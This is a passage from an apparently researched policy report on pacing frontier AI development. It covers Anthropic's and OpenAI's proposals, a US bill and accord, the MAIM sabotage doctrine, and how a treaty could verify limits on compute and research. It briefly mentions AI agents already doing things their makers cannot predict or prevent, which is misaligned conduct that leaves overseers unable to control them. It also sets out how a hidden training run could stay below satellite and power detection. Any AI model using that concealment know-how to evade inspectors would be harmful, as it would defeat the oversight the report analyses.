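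He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices, its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
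3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei does not use "pacing" to mean halting training. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models available then. They can learn more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Gan's result depends on the same condition, since extra time helps only if researchers learn from it.

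The embedded evaluators are the part of the plan that matters most to Fudenberg and Koh's argument, because they could shorten the time a firm's work stays hidden. To do that, they would have to tell rivals, or someone rivals trust, how fast the firm was moving. An evaluator who checks safety practices and reports only to the company does not make cheating easier to spot.

Amodei's competitors replied within days. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Musk and Hassabis also expressed support and that OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators. Hassabis had said in January that he would back a pause if everyone joined, and had since called for an international body to set standards for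 new models.

In a longer answer in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said OpenAI had begun writing a "safety case" before large reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is an explicit argument that the run will be safe. Earlier safety rules had focused on finished models. Altman accepted that such checks slow progress and thought them worthwhile, but he said pacing did not mean stopping.

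### A bill to stop and an accord without a speed limit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted something much stricter. On September 23 they unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a superintelligence. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems.

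The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what its sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which means forcing a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reports that the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and that the United States would seek agreements to prevent one elsewhere.

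A single law that covers every American company solves the problem of trust between them, because none has to wait for the others to go first. Much would depend on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors say is any AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or is able to destroy or disempower humanity. Before a company finished training a system, a regulator would have to judge whether it would meet that definition.

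The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Its sponsors hoped to make it a priority if Democrats won the November elections. Democrats did win, but the bill would still face a president who had promised to encourage superintelligence. Several employees of the leading companies endorsed it, including a member of OpenAI's safety staff.

Six days later, on September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promises to bring in an independent outside auditor and set up a committee of independent board members to oversee the results. The signatories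 will meet regularly to update their standards, and they say it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan applied the three-firm model to the Accord and found that it would not slow the race, because each firm would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits might lead firms to do more safety work, but in the model racing firms use part of that extra safety to go faster. The companies also don't have to publish what the auditors find, so the Accord does little to reveal a rival's hidden progress.

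### A six-week delay

In a second essay, published on November 30, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Anthropic also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to protect them from theft. Smaller research projects continued, so its progress will be delayed by somewhat less than six weeks. The company also held back general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

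A second measure deals with AI that helps build its own successor. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, though safety research may start immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

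The waiting period is the fourth of five principles Amodei proposes for a federal law. The others are risk assessments before each training run, mandatory outside testing with power to block a dangerous release, embedded evaluators, and pacing frontier development more generally. He now says only legislation can make every company comply.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence and to raise them as safety methods improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that they would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's. The proposal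 names nobody to verify compliance and sets no consequence for exceeding a limit.

OpenAI also wrote that it had suspended training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It complained that a laboratory that slows down on its own cannot tell whether others are slowing down too.

*Same Song, New Ticker* applies that complaint to Anthropic. No outsider saw the original November date or will see the new run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The company's share prospectus, filed on October 26, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic released new models on schedule in September and early November. It also decides for itself which work counts as safety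 work, which the 14-day rule exempts, and which counts as capability work.

The six-week delay is small compared with the slowdown that Gan's common rule would produce. In that model, if all three firms finished takeoff six weeks later, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 72 percent. If only one did, it would fall to about 74 percent. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, because a delay can set one company back considerably in the race and still do little for everyone's safety.

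The rest of the industry did not visibly slow down either. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Releases are a poor guide to how fast a company is training its next model, but outsiders have no better one.

### Who gains from a slower race

Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, who argue that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objects that laboratories with large legal teams would write the rules and shut newcomers out. He adds that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but says nothing about how to control the officials who could switch it off.

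The suspicion has a basis in the economics of contests. In a Tullock contest, firms that cut their spending together keep the same chances of winning and save the money. Companies that are burning cash would therefore gain from a joint slowdown even if AI were harmless.

The danger can still be real, and the details of a rule affect who benefits. A waiting period that applies only at the frontier slows the established leaders and gives followers time to catch up. Licenses and compulsory audits for every developer would burden small developers most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei also opposes using a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits or to stop states from passing stricter rules. A company seeking only protection would probably want both provisions.

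Antitrust law is a related difficulty. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition, and a joint promise to develop products more slowly resembles such an agreement. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. Altman does not think companies must wait for an exemption, and his examples, such as safety cases and independent auditors, are steps each company can take alone.

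Gan writes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition, and that even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks the law could treat a limit on the speed of research differently from an agreement on prices or output, but the model doesn't include prices, so it cannot show that an exemption would be harmless. A statute would avoid much of the problem because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private deal.

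Other critics think pacing does far too little. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, where a driver should brake instead of easing off the gas. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate" and doubts the company's strategy of competing at the frontier to set a good example. He argues that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's presence at the front encourages others to race.

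The strongest support for this view comes from Amodei's own account of the summer. If AI agents are already doing things their makers cannot predict or prevent, capabilities are ahead of safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms in that position have to pause before pacing can make them safe. Amodei's plan includes no measure of how far capabilities are ahead, so it cannot show whether a slower pace would be enough.

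The most common objection in Washington is that slowing down would let China take the lead. Amodei estimates the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that if every American company did the same. If American companies moved at half speed while Chinese ones continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would be gone in 14 months. Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because part of their progress comes from copying American models, but nobody knows by how much.

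Amodei proposes that the United States first lengthen its lead by tightening controls on chips, protecting better against theft and acting against companies that train on American models' answers. It could then use part of the lead to work on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Chinese officials describe the plan as an attempt to keep China behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, so a plan to keep China behind would give it little reason to slow down.

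## Stopping a rival by threat of sabotage

A government that is behind and doubts it can catch up could try to damage the leader's project. If the leader expects this, it may decide that rushing to build superintelligence is not worth it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

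### What the doctrine threatens

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's superintelligence project endangers a state either way, because the rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage if it keeps control of the system and might bring ruin on everyone if it loses control. Promises of good behavior would not help much, because nobody could hold the winner to them.

They therefore expect states to act before such a project is complete. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would start with the mildest step, which gives its rival a chance to back down before the next one.

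They expect a standoff because AI projects are hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily, that most laboratories have weak security, and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer could defend itself, but doing so would slow it down.

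Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is likely and want to make it more stable. They recommend that governments tell each other which projects they would attack, build data centers far from cities, and avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that rivals fear a breakout. They do not call for attacking any project today.

Several critics doubt that the threat would hold a rival back. They write in a personal capacity but work at RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting frontier development. For the threat to succeed, a state must see its rival's progress, both sides must know what would provoke an attack, the attack must work, and the rival must prefer backing down to retaliating.

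### Seeing progress and drawing a line

A better training method can matter as much as more chips, and it is much harder to see from outside. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. He worries that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence and attack, or that it might miss a new kind of model until it was too late. Each side could spy on the other to avoid such mistakes, but its agents could also steal, so the other side has reason to keep them out.

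Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to attack but would get them by threatening to attack. It could threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centers, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it does not make the threat more precise.

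Hendrycks's example of a line that nobody should cross is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a fleet to need months to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Abecassis thinks this leaves too little margin, since some researchers expect the process to move much faster. A developer could also automate slightly more of its research each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. Rivals could watch for that, but such a line would block advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits.

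Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail to make a line clear, a small early attack can show where it is.

The comparison is imperfect because a country gains little by almost attacking a power grid, while a company gains a great deal by almost automating its research. AI developers therefore have a commercial reason to work as close to the line as they can, and a vague line makes them more likely to test it.

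### Whether an attack would stop the project

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains of success. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial, and Abecassis thinks it would only cause delay, because developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the exercises he describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either.

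The RAND critics, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, add that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and argues that a developer who reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A determined racer would have to spend heavily on defenses, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. In an online reply to critics, a *Superintelligence Strategy* co-author counts stealing a model as a MAIM attack because theft narrows the gap between the two sides.

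A delay could matter greatly when leads are short. An attack that halted American progress for six months could erase most of a seven-month lead, if Chinese developers kept progressing without new American models to copy. But the two sides would then be almost level, and the race could resume. *Against racing to AGI* similarly predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress without halting it permanently. It also warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

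### Whether the leader would give way

The RAND critics argue that a threat to destroy a project gives its owner little reason to abandon it, because the owner loses the project either way and might as well continue and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would continue whatever the consequences if it expected attacks to escalate. A developer that gives up a dash for superintelligence can also still use its data centers to serve customers, while one that suffers a physical attack may lose them.

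The attacker also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centers and hiding its progress, though Wildeford and Delaney accept that this would be risky too.

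Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives rough probabilities for the main steps, with China as the attacker. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would attack in ways that delayed American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. He thinks American leaders would find it easier to yield if China limited its own AI development in return, and harder if yielding looked weak.

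### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence point by point. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a response | A launch, which is unmistakable | Gradual progress with no agreed threshold |
| Warning | Sensors detect missiles in time to respond | Rivals may miss the danger or misjudge it |
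| Identity of an attacker | Clear | Often unclear |
| Effect of a response | Almost certain devastation | Uncertain, and developers can rebuild |

Mazarr goes further and says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, because MAIM relies on both sides being ready to strike first. He and his colleagues warn that, with intelligence so uncertain, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

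Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which did not depend on Iran attacking anyone. They add that sabotage can discourage a developer even if the developer never learns who was responsible. But the Iranian comparison does not remove the problem of drawing a line, because progress toward superintelligence is not as clear a step as building a nuclear weapon.

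*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers on the balance between AI powers, commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania. In one paper, James Fearon argues that AI will not free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Disarming a nuclear power would take thousands of uncertain steps, and small chances of failure add up. If an attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 percent reliable, all of them would succeed only 37 percent of the time. The defender could also add decoys and move its weapons unpredictably.

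Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. Its economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China or South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. By the same reasoning, a country that grew enormously rich through AI still could not safely conquer a nuclear rival that had lost the AI race. If governments believed this, they would have much less reason to attack a leading AI project. Fearon worries more about AI helping terrorists and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

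However, governments may not believe it. In his paper for the same volume, Mueller argues that leaders' expectations of AI matter more than what it can really do. The United States should therefore avoid overselling AI's military power, though its companies have an interest in doing so. He also thinks China might not want to attack, because it could let Americans do the costly work at the frontier and then put the results to better use.

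Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, expects the greatest danger in the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence arrives, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because speed encourages developers to neglect safety and security. A short race would leave less time both for mistaken attacks and for correcting a mistaken belief about the rival.

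### When a strike looks worth it

A simple calculation shows how the side that is behind might decide whether to strike. Let p be the chance that the leader's project, if nobody interferes, ends in the leader's domination or in a loss of control. Let w be the chance that a strike starts a war, and s the chance that it prevents both of those outcomes. Either outcome counts as a loss of 100, and a war counts as a loss of W.

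Waiting then has an expected loss of 100p. Striking has an expected loss of wW from war, plus 100p(1 − s) from the chance that the strike fails. Striking is better when p is greater than wW/(100s).

Suppose a strike works half the time and has a 10 percent chance of starting a war three times as bad as the feared outcome. Count the feared outcome as a loss of 100. If p is 60 percent, waiting has an expected loss of 60. Striking has the same expected loss, 30 from war and 30 from failure. Above 60 percent, a strike looks worthwhile. The table shows the break-even value of p for other cases.

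| Chance that the strike starts a war | War as bad as the feared outcome, strike always works | War as bad, strike works half the time | War three times as bad, strike works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | Never |
| 40% | 40% | 80% | Never |

If losing an AI race would be only half as bad as leaders fear, as Fearon's argument might suggest, every figure in the table doubles. A believable promise of retaliation also raises the break point by raising the chance of war. A threat to retaliate only against the attacker's AI projects would deter less, because a state losing the race may welcome damage to both sides' projects. Mueller and his RAND colleagues compare this trade to giving up a rook in chess to take the opponent's queen.

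The formula also explains the appeal of low steps on the ladder. If war would be as bad as the feared outcome, a quiet attack with a 1 percent chance of starting a war and a 10 percent chance of working has a break point of 10 percent, the same as a missile strike that always works but has a 10 percent chance of starting a war. A government could therefore persuade itself to try sabotage that would probably fail, because it also seems unlikely to start a war. Repeated attempts add to the risk of war.

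Poor intelligence makes the decision much worse. Suppose that 5 percent of suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies raise the alarm for 80 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the harmless projects. Among 1,000 projects, they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 30 percent of alarms would be for real bids. In several cases in the table, a 30 percent chance would be enough to justify a strike, but about seven in ten of those strikes would hit a harmless project.

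If inspections cut false alarms to 1 percent of harmless projects, 81 percent of alarms would come from real bids. Attacks on harmless projects would become much rarer, and a real cheat would have more reason to fear an alarm. But a state that believed its rival could win within weeks might not have time to wait for better information.

### Threats behind an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as a temporary way to hold off a destabilizing race for some years while states build a system of inspections. They call it "scaffolding" for agreements that states can enforce. They argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown also uses the threat of sabotage to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

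The threat of sabotage would also make cheating less attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, where the worst a cheat faces is a renewed race. If the rival could destroy the cheat's lead, two states could keep a common pace even if each took longer to discover the other's work. The threat would have to be credible, and an agreement would help by defining what counts as cheating. Brundage similarly accepts security threats by a coalition in extreme cases, when a state has broken well-defined safety standards, but thinks preemptive strikes result partly from the lack of such standards.

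Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making their societies and data centers more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience, and tries neither to win the race nor to restrict it. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable to attack. Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no moment gives one side overwhelming power. He concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change governments' calculations.

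No government appears to have adopted MAIM as policy by late 2026. When Mazarr wrote early that year, neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and could stay ahead, and most reports described Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. The main American proposals that autumn relied on company promises, legislation and chip controls. Intelligence agencies may still be preparing to disrupt foreign AI projects, as Hendrycks and Khoja assume they would, but secret preparations cannot deter a rival that does not know about them.

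## How a limit on AI development can be checked

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections will eventually replace the threat of sabotage. Inspectors can only enforce rules about things they can measure. They could not enforce a plain ban on superintelligence, because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Most proposals therefore limit the inputs to AI development instead.

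| What a treaty could limit | What inspectors could examine | Why they might miss a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Electricity use, training code, network traffic | Developers can disguise training as other work |
| Number of chips in one place | Sales records, chip factories, buildings, cooling equipment | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Research into better methods | Staff, notes, code | Many experiments need only a few chips |
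| Use of AI to do AI research | Requests to models and the answers | Users can disguise requests, and the work needs few chips |

These limits support one another. If a treaty capped only the size of training runs, researchers could keep finding ways to train better models within that size, and the cap would restrict AI development less every year.

### The draft treaty

The most detailed set of rules comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. All four authors work at MIRI. They measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

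| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run first and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the banned amount of computation, and even the cheap DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much as the ban allows. The limit is deliberately below the current frontier because better methods would make a run of any given size more dangerous over time. A developer who wanted to train in the middle band, below the banned amount, would hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

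The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a declared facility. Owners could still use the chips to run existing models. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters, and would then have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would also follow each new chip from the factory to its data center.

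The two sets of limits fit together, because a small cluster needs a long time to do a large training run. The draft's appendix gives the time that clusters of various sizes would need to reach 10²⁴ operations, and the date by which its authors expect inspectors to have registered them:

| H100 chips | Time to reach the banned size | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
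| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, registration comes at about the time a cheat could break the limit. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters, since by the draft's own estimate finding them will take until the second year. The largest sites are easy to find but could be used to break the limit in an afternoon, so they need constant monitoring. The draft provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors that measure electricity, heat and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to check the results. They could slow the connections between chips, which would hinder training more than answering users' questions, because training needs chips to exchange far more data. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator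 would have to switch the chips off.

A country could ask for a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the request needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, gives countries no right to refuse them, although no country has ever used its procedure. The draft partly makes up for this veto by forbidding countries to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance.

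A country that suspected a violation would first ask the other side for an explanation. The other side would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft treaty allows cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities, including those of countries that never joined. These steps resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but the treaty would define in advance what could trigger them.

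### Which check fails first

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for enforcing agreements by controlling hardware. They divide the work into keeping declared chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to declared sites, and finding hidden chips. They then ask how well each would work if dangerous AI needed less and less computing power.

Declared chips are the easiest to control. Inspectors monitor each one, so it matters little whether a violation takes 10,000 chips or 100, although costs rise as the rules cover more sites. If every other method fails, inspectors can cut power to the chips.

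The supply of new chips can be controlled too, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three companies supply high-bandwidth memory. In the worst case, governments could stop production. Secret factories might become possible if weaker chips were enough to develop advanced AI, but a factory would still be easier to spot than the cluster it supplied.

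Nobody can switch off chips in a data center they have not found. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers, which relies on public sources, covers only 15 percent of the total.

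### A hidden training run

Suppose a government wants to secretly do a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit and a fifth the size of Grok 4's. On the draft's assumptions, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, so the run would take one chip about 1.16 million days. To finish in 100 days, the government would need about 11,600 chips. Including the rest of the equipment, they would draw about one kilowatt per chip, or 12 megawatts in total.

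If researchers found methods ten times as efficient, the same model would need 10²⁵ operations, and a second tenfold gain would reduce that to 10²⁴. The table uses the draft's 2025 chip price and the descriptions of cooling equipment in *How to Catch a GPU*.

| | Today's methods | 10 times as efficient | 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for a 100-day run | 11,600 | 1,160 | 116 |
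| Cost of the chips | $360 million | $36 million | $3.6 million |
| Power | 12 MW | 1.2 MW | 0.12 MW |
| Cooling | Cooling towers or large water chillers | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| Data centers worldwide of about this size or larger | 335 to 1,325 | 1,325 to 30,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |

With today's methods, the site stands out. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where a cooling tower would be unusual, since only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one. An automated search of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones, one of which drew 1.2 megawatts.

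A tenfold gain in efficiency removes the most useful sign of an AI cluster, its cooling equipment. The cluster's electricity use is then hard to tell apart from that of hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. After another tenfold gain, the cluster fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and a buyer might spread the purchase over several dealers without attracting attention. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on people who knew about the project, and a smaller project needs fewer people.

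These figures depend on several assumptions, including chip speed and training time. If the chips worked at a third of the assumed speed, the government would need about 35,000 chips and 35 megawatts today, but still only 3.5 megawatts after a tenfold gain in efficiency. A government willing to wait could train for nine months with today's methods, using only 4,200 chips and about 4 megawatts, which is already below the size that satellites reliably detect. A government in a hurry could instead use better methods to finish in 10 days at the original site, leaving inspectors less time to react.

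Deliberate concealment makes checking harder. For example, a site with its own generators leaves no trace in a power company's records. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Their 10-megawatt figure rests on one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. The study does not cover consumer graphics chips, which might also become useful for training.

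A higher limit is easier to check because breaking it takes more chips and power. The four proposals in the study that limit training runs set the limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Breaking the highest limit in 100 days would take 116,000 chips and 116 megawatts. However, that limit would also let everyone legally do training runs up to a thousand times larger than the MIRI draft allows.

Any fixed limit also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year, which is about tenfold in two years. A single discovery can have almost as large an effect. By the same estimate, the transformer cut the operations needed about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips, but allow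 research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis.

### Checking what researchers do

Research is harder to monitor than training. About half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used fewer than eight H100s, according to a study cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The draft treaty would leave clusters of that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could find them all. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers eventually need more chips to learn which ones are worth pursuing.

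For now, researchers may be easier to track than chips. Scher puts the number who matter to frontier AI development in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, with an official from each researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Inspectors could also watch for experts who disappear from their usual jobs. In 1994, governments set up a center that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, partly so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

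Companies that used to build frontier models would face closer checks. They might have to keep notes, code changes and experiment logs for inspectors to examine, and groups of employees from different departments might have to sign statements that no banned work was going on. Inspectors could work at these companies full time, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. They would go further than the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed, who would not enforce a research ban.

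Finding secret projects requires other methods, and Scher ranks whistleblowers first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report fraud 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects as a result, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. Scher also considers polygraphs, which American intelligence agencies use on their own staff, but accepts that scientists have not shown them to be reliable.

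One proposal for catching secret research is to have inspectors review the code for every training run on declared clusters and ask where any unfamiliar method came from. This could work because a group might discover a better method on eight hidden chips but would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. The check fails if the group also has a large hidden cluster, and Scher concludes that secret data centers are the hardest problem for a research ban too.

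Automated research would weaken many of these checks. If AI systems do the work, a secret project needs chips and a capable model but very few experts, so fewer people could be interviewed or could report it. The draft treaty concentrates on training partly because, in August 2025, its drafters did not think existing models obviously contributed much to AI research. By September 2026, Amodei was saying that AI was helping to build the next AI. A treaty signed now would therefore also have to control how people use existing models.

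Companies already run software that scans users' requests for dangerous content, and they could also have it flag AI research. Proving to a foreign inspector that the software covers every chip would be much harder. Monitoring AI systems more closely would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people. Scher warns that governments could use many of the other methods for political repression, and Max Hodak raised a similar objection when he spoke of a surveillance state.

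### What works in the laboratory

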